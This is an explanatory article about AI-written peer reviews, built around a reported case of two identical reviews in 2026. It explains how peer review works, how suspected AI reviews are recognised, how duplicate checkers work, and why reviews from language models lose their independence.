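# AI-written peer reviews at scientific journals and the case of two identical reviews

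## What was reported in November 2026, and how does peer review work?

In peer review, independent experts check a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. Each expert writes a report, called a review or referee report. Some reviewers now have a language model write the report for them. A language model is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. A review is AI-written if its judgments and wording come mainly from a language model.

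In November 2026, scientific journals reportedly flagged AI-written peer reviews. The reviews were long, focused on methodology and looked precise at first glance. In one case two reviews were identical. The available sources do not identify the journal or the reviewers, and the cause of the match is unknown.

The case is an anecdote for now, so it cannot show how often such cases occur. Identical wording does not by itself prove that a language model was involved, since a shared template or one person using two reviewer accounts would produce the same result. The case is still relevant to peer review, which relies heavily on reviewers reaching their judgments separately.

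### Other complaints that month

Also in November 2026, researchers with papers under review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large yearly machine-learning conference, complained publicly that they had received reviews they suspected were AI-written. Their accounts rely on scores from detectors, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A researcher who has just read a harsh review also has a motive to think badly of the reviewer, so the complaints are better evidence of distrust than of how many ICLR reviews were AI-written.

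LaLIST's *L’évaluation de la recherche par les pairs* (2026), a notice of 18 November, points to an interview with Jalal Fadili, who heads AISSAI, the AI centre of France's national research organisation, the CNRS. Its headline describes peer review as at a breaking point, with reviewers themselves getting help from language models.

Editors had a related worry about the papers they were receiving. Anna Wexler, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania and edits a bioethics journal, discussed it on American public radio on 5 November. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), she describes AI as putting "a kind of gloss or a kind of sheen" on articles whose underlying argument is not quite there. Wexler was talking about manuscripts, so her remark is not evidence about reviews, though it would also fit a review that seems precise until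 someone reads it closely.

### The path of a manuscript

At a journal, the process starts when the authors upload their manuscript to its website. The manuscript goes to an editor, who chooses the reviewers, reads their reviews and decides whether to publish it. At most journals, the editors are working researchers who edit alongside their research, though some large journals employ full-time editors. The editor reads the manuscript before choosing reviewers and can reject it immediately if it is outside the journal's subject or plainly too weak, which researchers call a desk rejection.

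If the manuscript passes the initial screening, the editor looks for reviewers. Candidates come from the manuscript's reference list, the journal's database of past reviewers, and sometimes names the authors suggest. The editor tries to leave out anyone with a stake in the result, such as a recent co-author or a colleague in the same department. Many invitees decline or never answer, so an editor who wants two reviews may have to invite many more than two people.

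A reviewer who accepts receives the manuscript and a deadline, typically a few weeks away. The review usually opens with a short summary of the paper, which lets the editor see whether the reviewer has understood it. The main objections come next, followed by smaller points such as unclear figures or missing references. Most journals also ask for a recommendation (accept, revise or reject) and provide a separate box for remarks that only the editor will see.

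Reviewers advise the editor, who makes the decision. An editor can overrule any or all of the reviewers, but few do so without careful thought. Papers are seldom accepted unchanged, and a favorable first decision is usually an invitation to revise. The authors then send a new version with a rebuttal, a written answer to the points in the reviews, and the editor may send both to the same reviewers for a second round. The process often takes months.

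The rebuttal matters for the November reports because authors who want their paper published have to answer every objection, even one the reviewer spent no time on. They must either run another analysis or explain why none is needed. A long list of methodological comments therefore takes a lot of work to answer, but a reviewer can now produce one with very little effort by using a language model.

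### Why reviewers are unpaid, anonymous and bound to confidentiality

Nearly all of this work is unpaid. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes reviewing as a voluntary service to the reviewer's discipline and profession, and notes that much of it falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. By custom, researchers review other people's papers in return for the time several others spend reviewing each of theirs. Universities pay researchers' salaries and generally treat reviewing as part of the job, although it counts for little in hiring and promotion. Some reviewers are paid, including the well-compensated human experts whose reviews King and Worthington (2026) compared with AI output in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*.

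Peer review is an obvious candidate for automation because it is unpaid, has a deadline, and earns the reviewer no credit outside the editor's office. Verma calls the temptation "real" for overworked junior researchers. The workload is also growing. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Science Media Center Germany's announcement of a press briefing held on 2 October, describes journals receiving ever more submissions, which they and their reviewers lack the capacity to check thoroughly.

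Reviewers are usually anonymous to the authors so that they can be frank. A junior researcher may have to tell a famous one that the central experiment does not work, and the famous one may sit on a hiring committee next year. In many fields the reviewer knows who the authors are, but other journals and many conferences hide the names on both sides. Anonymity also means that a careless review does almost no harm to its writer's reputation, and that authors who suspect AI wrote a review cannot ask the reviewer about it. They can only complain to the editor, who knows the reviewer's name.

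Reviewers promise to keep manuscripts confidential to protect authors. Someone who reads unpublished work early could take the idea or publish a competing result first. The manuscript may also contain patient data or an unpatented invention. *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, published on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, says that giving a manuscript to an AI tool may breach duties of copyright, confidentiality, privacy and data security. Any breach would occur when the manuscript is uploaded, regardless of the quality of the resulting review.

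The same article's second argument concerns the reviewer's agreement with the editor, who asked a specific person for the review. If that person accepts, secretly gives the manuscript to a colleague or graduate student, and submits the result as their own, Daily Nous calls it fraud, and holds that it is still fraud when the substitute is an AI. The comparison is fair, but it depends largely on the secrecy. Senior researchers properly share reviews with their students when the editor has agreed. A reviewer who told the editor about the AI beforehand would not be deceiving anyone, and the remaining questions would be whether the journal permits it and what happens to the manuscript once it leaves the reviewer's computer.

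### Why an editor wants two or more independent reviews

One reason to use more than one reviewer is that a paper on a new drug may need someone who knows the disease and someone who knows the statistics, and few people are good at both.

The other reason is that reviewers miss things. Suppose two reviewers work separately and each has an even chance of noticing a certain flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75 percent. If the second review is a copy of the first, the chance stays at 50 percent. An editor who doesn't notice that the reviews are identical is then worse off than with a single review, because the repeated criticism looks like confirmation.

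Independent reviewers disagree a lot. King and Worthington list low agreement between reviewers among the well-known weaknesses of peer review, along with bias and a failure to catch major errors. The best-known measurements come from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, whose organisers sent roughly a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5 percent in 2014, 50.6 percent in 2021). NeurIPS accepted about one paper in four in those years, so if the committees had chosen at random, one would have rejected about three quarters of the papers that the other accepted.

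This disagreement is uncomfortable for authors, but it is partly what editors want. Two people with different training will see different problems in the same manuscript, and an editor can learn from both. The disagreement also explains why a word-for-word match is so striking, since reviewers who cannot agree on whether to accept a paper are not going to write the same sentences about its sampling method by accident.

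### How conferences differ from journals

In most sciences, researchers present their work at conferences and publish it in journals. In computer science, and especially in AI, the leading conferences also publish full papers, which they select through peer review. A paper at one of these conferences counts for as much as a journal article does in other fields.

Conference review follows the same basic steps as journal review but works quite differently in practice. A journal takes manuscripts all year, and an editor picks reviewers for each one by hand. At a conference, thousands of papers arrive for a single deadline, software helps match them with a large pool of reviewers, and everyone works to the same calendar. Authors get a short period to write a rebuttal, a senior committee member weighs the reviews, and the decision follows on a fixed date. Papers normally don't get a second round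 with months to revise. Many reviewers have submitted competing papers themselves, and some conferences require authors to review.

Verma reports nearly 29,000 submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about double the year before, from 75,000 different authors. The reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people. ICLR's 2026 edition had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. That is about four reviews per paper and four per reviewer, all due at around the same time. Journal reviewers more often have one manuscript to review at a time.

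Another reason conferences dominate the research on AI-written reviews is that ICLR puts its reviews online, including those of rejected papers, so anyone can download them and use a detector to count the suspicious ones. Most journals don't publish their reviews, so outsiders mostly depend on what editors and publishers choose to disclose. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences work with language models every day and review several papers at once against a deadline, so figures from these conferences may be a poor guide to a journal of medieval history, or even to one in cardiology.

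### AI-written, AI-edited and the two errors of a detector

Reviewers also use language models for much smaller jobs. In an AI-edited review, the reviewer reads the manuscript, forms an opinion and writes the review, perhaps in rough English, then asks a chatbot to polish the wording. *The Rise of AI-Generated Peer Reviews*, published by the small RST Journal, makes a similar distinction. It summarizes guidance from the publisher Wiley and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct. According to the summary, reviewers may use AI to refine the language of a finished report and should tell the editor if they do, but they may not upload the manuscript and base the review on the output.

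Many cases fall in between. A reviewer might write five objections and have the model expand them into two pages. Another might read the paper, ask the model what is wrong with it, and keep the three points that seem right. The useful test is whether the judgments came from the reviewer or the model, and only the reviewer knows that for certain.

AI-written reviews are sometimes disclosed. At the 2026 AAAI conference, the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review, according to King and Worthington. Because of the labels, nobody was misled. The November complaints concern reviews that were presented as the work of a human expert.

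A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly flags. Neither figure is the probability that a particular flagged review is AI-written, because that also depends on what share of the reviews it checks are AI-written. Because a detector analyzes only the text, a reviewer who studied the manuscript for two days and then had a chatbot correct the English may get much the same score as one who had a chatbot write the review and never read the manuscript.

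## What does an AI-written review look like, and why does it seem precise?

Authors and editors who suspect that a review is AI-written tend to describe a long document, often in bullet points, with requests for more analyses, controls and robustness checks (repeats of an analysis with different choices, to see whether the result holds). The paper already answers some of the review's points, and occasionally the review cites a study that doesn't exist. It contains little about whether the main claim is right or matters. Few suspected reviews have all these features, and hurried people have always written reviews with some of them.

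### What authors and editors saw

The most fully documented case involves a linguistics article submitted to a journal's special issue. *Personal experience with AI-generated peer reviews* (Lo Vecchio, 2025) describes the two anonymous reviews it received in December 2023, which were 915 and 857 words long. They were in nearly perfect English, and their recommendations all concerned how the article was put together and didn't really engage with its argument. One reviewer complained that the order of topics "lacks linearity and can be abrupt at times", and Lo Vecchio asked in a note to the editors, "Where exactly in the piece?"

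Lo Vecchio then tested the suspicion with AI detectors, dropping six that failed to recognise plain ChatGPT output reliably. Most of the remaining ten rated the reviews as machine-written and the same reviewers' later messages as human. However, GPTZero put the second review at 83 percent human, and Originality AI rated both later messages as mostly AI. Lo Vecchio also gave ChatGPT the article and the journal's review questions. The output made the same general points as the reviews and shared phrases with them, such as "further enrich the reader's understanding".

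Lo Vecchio concedes that the reviewers could have independently found the same faults as the model. Both reviewers said English was not their first language and stood by their recommendations, so they may have used a chatbot only to polish their own opinions. The journal took no position on whether AI had written the reviews.

Those reviews date from the first year or so of ChatGPT and read like general writing advice. Later accounts focus more on methods. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (Pam, 2025) reposts a *Nature* news story about Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who submitted work to the ICLR 2026 conference. He describes the reviews as "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and says they requested statistical analyses that reviewers in the field don't normally ask for. He offered a reward to anyone who could check the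 conference for AI text, and Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, scanned all of the conference's reviews.

Hong (2025), the author of *My paper was probably reviewed by AI*, is an associate editor at an environmental science journal and had just had a paper rejected by a journal. The rejected paper presented a method of chemical analysis. In the second round of review, one reviewer raised entirely new objections, including that the paper did not examine how animals feed or mate. The reviewer also said the repeatability of the analysis was poorly explained, although several sections dealt with it. As an editor, Hong sees five recurring weaknesses in reviews of this kind: vague language, criticism that misunderstands the paper's scope, objections the authors have already addressed, contradictory reasoning, and a tone that lacks a thoughtful reviewer's empathy.

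Hong generated a review with a language model and compared it with the suspected one. The similarity was "striking", but Hong already suspected AI and knew which text was which. The journal's editor thought it highly unlikely that the reviewer had used AI. Several readers objected in the comments that a suspicion is not evidence, and one pointed out that experienced academics have had papers rejected on much weaker grounds. The readers are right about this case, since vague and contradictory reviews were common long before ChatGPT.

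To spot AI-written reviews, the economist Joshua Gans looks for pedantic complaints about formatting, requests for "empirical confirmation" of purely theoretical papers, and reviewers who complain that the proofs are missing and then comment on them in detail. He once received five reviews of a paper and suspected that AI had written one, the most favourable. Pangram's detector flagged that review and two others, one of them only in the part after the opening summary. If the detector was right, Gans missed two of the three even though he knew the signs.

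Heng Li, a computational biologist, saw AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper Li was reviewing. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) describes no test of that review. Li doubts that a detector's report could settle such a case, because a reviewer can always say the AI only polished a draft. Li is more concerned that the authors have to answer every point.

*AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (Nesseler, 2026) gives an editor's account, the closest to the November 2026 reports. Nesseler was guest-editing a paper with solid statistics and a weaker theoretical part, and chose two reviewers for their knowledge of the theory. Both wrote mainly about the statistics. One criticised the power analysis (a calculation of how many observations a study needs) and proposed a different statistical model. Both reviews had much the same structure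 and ended by asking for more on ethics, although the paper already had a full paragraph on it. Nesseler suspected that the reviewers had used AI but did not test this. The suspicion rests partly on the mismatch between what the reviewers knew and what they wrote about, which AI-text detectors cannot measure, though a theorist is free to comment on statistics.

Leftover chatbot text is much stronger evidence of AI use than style is. DailyAI's *AI stirs up trouble in the science peer review process* (2025) reports that the ecologist Timothée Poisot received a review containing the sentence "Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity and structure." The reviewer almost certainly used a chatbot. But the sentence describes a revision, so the reviewer may have written the first draft, and the judgments could still be the reviewer's own.

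### Length and lists

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) measured some of these features by having models review 50 submissions to the conference ICLR and 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications* that people had already reviewed. GPT-5's reviews of the conference papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews. For the journal papers, the averages were 1,306 and 550. The median GPT-5 review contained 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in the median human review. The models' reviews more often included proposals for further experiments or analyses, while human reviewers more often asked for a clarification or a change of wording.

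The reviews that people submit differ much less in length. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICLR reviews classed by a detector as fully AI-generated averaged 507 words, while the rest averaged 424. Reviewers may be trimming the output or asking for something shorter. Length also depends on the instructions, so a short review may still be AI-written. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) told their AI reviewers to make at most five points about each paper. They made about four, fewer than half as many as the average human reviewer.

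AI reviews also give authors more judgments than human reviews do, but less help acting on them. *PeerReveal* (2026), a study of AI-review detection, counts an average of 18.3 evaluative statements in each AI review and 6.9 in each human one. AI reviews average 4.5 constructive suggestions, compared with 7.2 in human reviews.

Formatting can also be a clue. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes points that open with a bold label of two or three words and a colon, followed by requests for a larger test set or more ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. Emi says the requested ablations are often very similar to ones already in the paper. Pangram has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check a review for bold labels. However, the labels are easy to remove, and some people write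 that way without AI.

### Points already answered and references that don't exist

A request for something the paper already contains suggests that nobody read the paper properly. *Artificial Intelligence as a Scientific Copilot in Analytical Chemistry* discusses reviewer reports that ask authors to fix things they had already presented correctly. It also mentions stock phrases and recommendations outside the paper's scope. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes an ICLR reviewer who objected to "too much empty space" in a paper. The model had probably received the text without the figures and treated the gaps as blank areas.

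AI reviewers can also lose track of material spread across a long paper and its supplementary files. Kim and colleagues found this to be a recurring weakness when they asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A model that has lost track of a table in the supplement may report that the table is missing, in the same confident tone as everything else.

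Because of how they write, language models can produce a reference with plausible authors, title and year for a paper that does not exist. ICLR's organisers list invented references, false claims and misrepresentations among the faults of very poor reviews. An invented reference is easier to establish than a vague style because an editor can search for the paper. If a search finds nothing, that is good evidence that the reviewer did not check the text, though people garble references too.

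### Why methodological criticism comes easily to a language model

Methodological objections come from a fairly short list. The sample may be too small or the control group unsuitable. A confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, may explain the result. The authors may have chosen the wrong statistical test, or the result may disappear under slightly different assumptions. At least one of these objections will fit almost any study that uses data.

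Textbooks, reporting checklists and published reviews constantly repeat the same standard objections, so language models have had many examples of the wording to learn from. To produce a passable comment, a model only has to combine one of these objections with a few details from the abstract. "The authors should control for income," for example, fits a study of diet, schooling or voting. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), a detection study, uses this habit as a marker, scoring each review on how heavily it relies on formulaic criticism such as "needs ablation study".

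Judging which objections matter is harder. A reviewer has to work out how the conclusion depends on each step of the study, then judge whether a fault in one step would overturn it or only make it slightly less certain. That often takes knowledge of the field, because a sample that is far too small for a survey may be more than enough for a study of a rare disease. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study found that AI reviewers had a limited grasp of such conventions and tended to inflate minor issues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors surveyed in the AAAI conference's pilot also complained of inflated minor issues. Hamroun's *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) found that four models recommended major revision or rejection in about three quarters of their reviews of published journal articles, yet caught only 17 to 60.5 percent of the serious flaws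 planted in those articles.

*Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) finds that the models concentrate on methods, experiments and technical validity, and tend to overlook the problem a paper addresses and whether its contribution is new. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also finds that human reviewers criticise novelty more than the models do. It suggests that people short of time often avoid checking every technical detail, so the models' focus on methods could fill a gap.

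An AI-written review looks precise because it uses specialists' vocabulary. Until recently, someone who wrote a page about statistical power and confounders had probably studied statistics, so an editor could reasonably take the page as a sign of expertise and effort. A language model can produce that page for a reviewer who has no expertise and made no effort, and an editor from a neighbouring field can't easily tell it from an expert's. Emi relays the economist Alex Imas's argument that checking whether an AI review is good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper.

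Some of the points are also correct. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists rated many AI criticisms as accurate and important. Nesseler considered the statistical recommendations "basically all fine" but doubted that they would improve a paper already full of robustness checks. Authors can answer a false claim by pointing to the page that refutes it, but declining a reasonable request may annoy the reviewer, so many will just run the extra analysis. At half a day each, 30 such requests would take three working weeks.

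### A generic comment and a careful one

Suppose a trial tests a phone app that reminds people to take their blood-pressure tablets. The researchers randomly assign 200 patients either to use the app or to go without it. After twelve weeks they report that the app users missed 6 percent of their doses and the other patients 14 percent, and they conclude that the app works. (The study and both comments below are invented.) One reviewer writes:

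> The sample size is relatively modest, and a formal power analysis would strengthen the study. The authors should control more rigorously for potential confounders such as age, income and other illnesses. Additional robustness checks would increase confidence in the findings.

Another writes:

> According to page 6, app users recorded each dose by tapping a button, while nurses counted everyone else's leftover tablets. Table 3 also gives tablet counts for 41 of the app users, who missed 13 percent of their doses. Measured the same way, the two groups hardly differ.

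The editor can check the comment about tablet counts in a few minutes because it cites a page and a table. The comment about sample size doesn't point to any specific place in the paper.

The request for a power analysis and more controls would fit a trial of a diet or a reading programme almost word for word, but the objection about tapping and counting applies only to this trial.

**Would the conclusion change if the comment were right?** A power analysis would not remove a difference that the trial has already found. Random assignment tends to balance age, income and illness between the groups, so adjusting for them would probably change little. But the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 1 in the tablet counts. Those 41 patients may be unusual, and the authors may have a good reply, but without one they can't claim that the app works.

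These tests assess the comment but cannot identify who wrote it, because a tired human reviewer could easily write the generic comment and a language model can sometimes write the careful one. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an AI reviewer argued that a central calculation in a paper on molecular simulation could fail. The reviewer quoted the paper, a line of its submitted code and the software's manual, so the criticism would fit few other papers.

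Pointing to a specific part of a paper is also becoming a weaker sign of a careful review. When Fichtl and colleagues compared the ICLR reviews, GPT-5's were more detailed than the human ones. A model can easily add "in Table 2" to a stock request for confidence intervals. To find out whether the request matters, the editor still has to look at Table 2 and work out what the paper's conclusion draws from it.

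## How can two reviewers send in the same review?

When two reviews of a manuscript are identical, a person or a program has probably copied the text. The text may come from a person, a language model or a stock of old reviews, and the wording alone doesn't show which. An editor can learn more by checking the reviewers' user accounts and other reviews in the journal's files, and by asking the two reviewers.

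### Mistakes, double accounts and shared drafts

The simplest cause is an error by the journal's office or its software. An assistant may paste one report into two places, or the submission system may attach one file to both reviewers' records. In that case, the second reviewer wrote a different report or never sent one, and the editor can settle the matter with one email.

One person may also control both accounts. Some authors, when invited to suggest reviewers, have named invented experts or given false email addresses for real ones. Retraction Watch's *The Peer Review Scam* (2014) describes how the publisher BioMed Central found about 50 papers in its system whose authors had recommended fake reviewers. Five of the papers had already been published. Such accounts tend to leave evidence outside the review. For example, the same author may have suggested both reviewers, or both reports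 may have come from one internet address. The reviews are also likely to be favourable, since the aim is to get the paper accepted.

Editors can overlook such signs. Retraction Watch's *Editors say they missed fairly obvious clues of third party tampering* (2016) describes editors who missed them and later printed the fake reviews in an editorial in their journal. Still, someone who invents two experts has every reason to word their reviews differently, so submitting identical ones would be a careless way to commit this fraud.

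Two genuine reviewers may also share a draft. An editor can easily invite two friends, or a professor and a former student, without knowing it. If they discuss the paper and write one report, each may send it in. Joint reviewing is often legitimate. IOP Publishing, which belongs to the Institute of Physics, lets up to three colleagues work on a report if the editorial team knows who wrote it and only one of them submits it. Two reviewers who misunderstood a rule like that could submit identical reviews without meaning to deceive anyone, and would probably say so if asked. However, IOP Publishing's *Ethics for reviewers* classes submitting a report in someone else's name as misconduct, whether that person is real or fictional.

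Any of these causes can also involve AI. Someone with two accounts could generate one review with a chatbot and submit it twice, or two friends could share a review that a chatbot drafted.

### Templates and review mills

Many reviewers reuse their own text. A statistician who pastes the same paragraph about reporting standards into every review saves time, and the paragraph may be good advice. Reuse becomes a problem when the whole review consists of such paragraphs.

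Reviewers in a review mill submit the same text on purpose. *Gaming the peer review system*, a study of one mill in gynaecological oncology, describes a network of researchers who write generic reviews and ask authors to cite the network's own work. After finding the first example by chance, the investigators searched the web for the same boilerplate comments, coded the reviews they found for similarity, and compared them with 59 reviews of the same articles by other people. M. Ángeles Oviedo-García had already argued in *Scientometrics* in 2024 that review mills go further than reviewers who plagiarise themselves or each other.

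For *The world's laziest peer reviewer*, Richardson (2025) downloaded more than 600,000 review documents for over 85,000 articles at 14 BMC journals, which are part of Springer Nature. According to the newsletter Scalene (2025), the search began with a shallow review in *BMC Cancer* and turned up many nearly identical ones that pushed citations to one group of researchers. Members of the group had signed some of the reviews, and others were anonymous but used the same wording.

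Scalene calls this strong evidence of a review mill and suspects that AI helped. This remains an allegation, and copying and pasting would explain the repeated wording without AI. The wording also can't prove who wrote the anonymous reviews, because anyone can copy a published review.

Templates also turn up in ordinary journals. In *Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*, Labbé, Hubert and colleagues compared 148,159 reviews from 2015 to 2025, more than 90 percent of them from journals. Depending on the dataset, 8 to 12 percent of the reviews shared a sequence of at least ten words with another review, not counting common words such as "the" and "of". Only about 0.5 to 1.3 percent were highly similar to another review as a whole. Different, identifiable reviewers had used some of the same very generic passages. Some of these reviews date from after ChatGPT's release, so AI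 may account for part of the repetition, but the researchers did not set out to measure that.

An editor can test for a template by searching other reviews for the same text. A template has to fit many manuscripts, so it contains little that is specific to any of them. If two identical reviews discuss a particular number in the manuscript's third table, a template can't explain that part, and the editor can reconsider whether the two reviewers worked from the same draft.

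### How a duplicate checker works

*New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* (Holst, 2026) introduced the Duplicate Review Checker, a machine-learning tool that finds reports reviewers have sent in for more than one manuscript. IOP Publishing announced in May 2026 that the tool had processed around half a million reviews going back to 2020. In nearly 2,500 cases, or about one review in 200, more than 60 percent of a review closely matched another one. Some of the matching reports concerned different manuscripts and carried different reviewers' names.

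IOP Publishing's *Duplicate Review Checker* page says the tool now runs at all of the publisher's own journals and some partner journals, where it alerts the editorial team to possible duplicates that staff must then investigate. The figures cover several kinds of reuse, so they don't show how many of the 2,500 cases came from review mills or involved AI.

The trade magazine Research Information's *Peer review beyond trust* describes the tool as looking for significant text overlap between reviews. IOP's machine learning is likely to be more elaborate than the following method, but a simple checker can work by cutting each text into overlapping sequences of three words. Take these two invented sentences:

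> The authors should explain how they chose the sample size.

> The authors should explain why they chose the sample size.

Each sentence has ten words, which form eight three-word sequences, starting with "the authors should" and "authors should explain". The two sentences differ in one word, which appears in three of the eight sequences. The other five match, so the overlap is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. Longer sequences are less likely to match by accident, but one changed word then changes more of them.

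Suppose the second reviewer had written "Please justify the number of participants." The request is nearly the same, but the sentence shares no three-word sequence with the first one, so the overlap falls to zero. This kind of checker is good at finding copied text, but it would miss two reviewers who made the same point in different words, which usually happens when both consult the same language model.

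### Why two runs of a model seldom match word for word

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every word-piece (a short word or part of a longer one) that it could add next. After "The sample size is", the probabilities might be 70 percent for "small", 20 percent for "modest" and 10 percent for "limited". The software draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

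If two reviewers separately give the model the same manuscript and the same instructions, their texts match at this step only if both runs draw the same word. The chance of that is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54 percent. Once the texts differ, each run continues from its own version, so the texts tend to diverge further. One review may end up with a request for a power analysis and the other with a question about how widely the findings apply.

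Most steps are more predictable, because grammar or the previous pieces nearly settle what comes next. Suppose that two runs that have matched so far agree on the next piece with probability 0.9. For a review of 600 pieces, which is roughly 450 words, the chance of a complete match is

0.9^600 ≈ 3.5 × 10^−28,

or less than one in a billion billion billion. This is only an illustration, since the real probability changes from piece to piece, and the answer depends heavily on the 0.9. With a probability of 0.99 the chance of a complete match would be about 1 in 400, and with 0.999 it would be about 55 percent.

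Unusual settings can bring the probability that close to 1. Programmers who use a model directly can often lower its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each draw. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable piece. The same input should then give the same output, although tiny rounding differences between runs can still change the text. Both reviewers would also need to use the same version of the model, the same file and the same instructions. Two strangers typing their own requests into a chatbot are unlikely to meet those conditions.

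A website that generates a review at the press of a button might meet these conditions, since it can give every user the same hidden instructions and settings. It might also store the first review and return it to the next person who uploads the same manuscript. An editor who suspects this should ask both reviewers which tool they used.

Models trained specifically to write reviews may also produce less varied reviews than ordinary chatbots. *ScholarPeer* (2026), which presents an automated reviewing system, reports that such models scored about 0.01 to 0.02 on a measure of diversity between reviews, compared with 0.43 for human committees. Other AI reviewers scored up to 0.25, and the ScholarPeer system scored 0.31. Such low diversity makes near-copies more plausible, but it does not mean the reviews are identical word for word.

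Even the verdict of a general-purpose model can change from run to run. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed the same ICLR papers ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, repeated its score for only 56.5 percent of the papers. If a model often can't reproduce a single number, two of its full-length reviews are very unlikely to match by chance. A long exact match therefore suggests copying, or a tool with fixed settings or stored answers.

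### The same points in different words

Reviews from separate runs still resemble each other because the same model, with the same learned habits, is reading the same paper. Some of the resemblance is in short phrases. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers and found that Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers. The most common phrase in the GPT reviews appeared for 13.3 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1 percent. An editor who finds a few short matching phrases in two otherwise different reviews shouldn't conclude that one reviewer copied the other.

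The more important resemblance is in the criticisms. When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers were three models from three companies, so reviewers who use different chatbots may still send the editor much the same criticisms.

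Models also share mistakes outside peer review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Garg and colleagues, tested more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. This is probably because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

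These experiments used reviews that researchers had generated themselves. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) looked for the same pattern in reviews that conferences and journals had received. A language model listed the separate problems in each review and identified those that also appeared in another review of the same paper. Gusev then divided the number of shared problems by the number in the review with fewer. If one review raises ten problems, another raises five, and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 20 percent.

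At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0 percent in the 2026 edition to 21.3 percent in the 2027 edition. Reviews still listed slightly over seven problems each, but a third review of a paper now added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12. Among journals, overlap rose most between 2019–2023 and 2026 at the F1000 platforms (5.8 percentage points) and PLOS (2.5 points).

Gusev ran a detector over the reviews to see whether AI was involved. Two flagged reviews overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 4.5 points at ICLR in 2026–2027 and by 5.4 points across five journal sources. Similar wording might have made the points easier to match, so Gusev also had a model polish human reviews from before 2023 without changing their content. This raised the overlap by only 0.5 points.

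AI-written reviews are probably part of the explanation, but the evidence for this is indirect. The detector also flags many reviews that a model only polished. Overlap at ICLR rose even between unflagged reviews, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, either because the detector missed some use of AI or because human reviewers' comments had become more alike for another reason. A language model did the counting, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

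Other results show that models differ widely as reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 of the errors and all the systems together caught 93, so each additional system had a fair chance of finding a new error. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate when an editor pools several reviews. Hamroun tested four models on 200 published journal articles. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the articles, and another did so for all of them.

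Reviews from different models can differ in harshness and still raise the same criticisms. An editor comparing two suspicious reviews should therefore ignore the recommendations and check whether the unusual criticisms match. Nearly every reviewer may mention a small sample, so agreement on that means little. A common source is much more likely if both reviews make the same mistake about what the paper did.

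### What an editor loses when reviews are not independent

Two reviews from the same model can mislead an editor in the same way identical reviews do, by making one opinion look like two, and the editor is less likely to notice when the wording differs. This also hurts authors, who have a harder time persuading an editor that an objection is mistaken when two reviewers have raised it.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), by Mueller and colleagues, is the most direct test of how much independence matters. Up to eight models from different families reviewed each of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. A typical model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.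 Their combined reviews also missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

A standard formula from statistics helps explain how eight reviewers can be worth fewer than three. Suppose that *n* reviewers are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*. Their average score is then as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

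independent reviewers. If *r* is 0, eight reviewers count as eight. If *r* is 0.3, a value chosen here only as an example, they count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6. Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which in this example is about 3.3.

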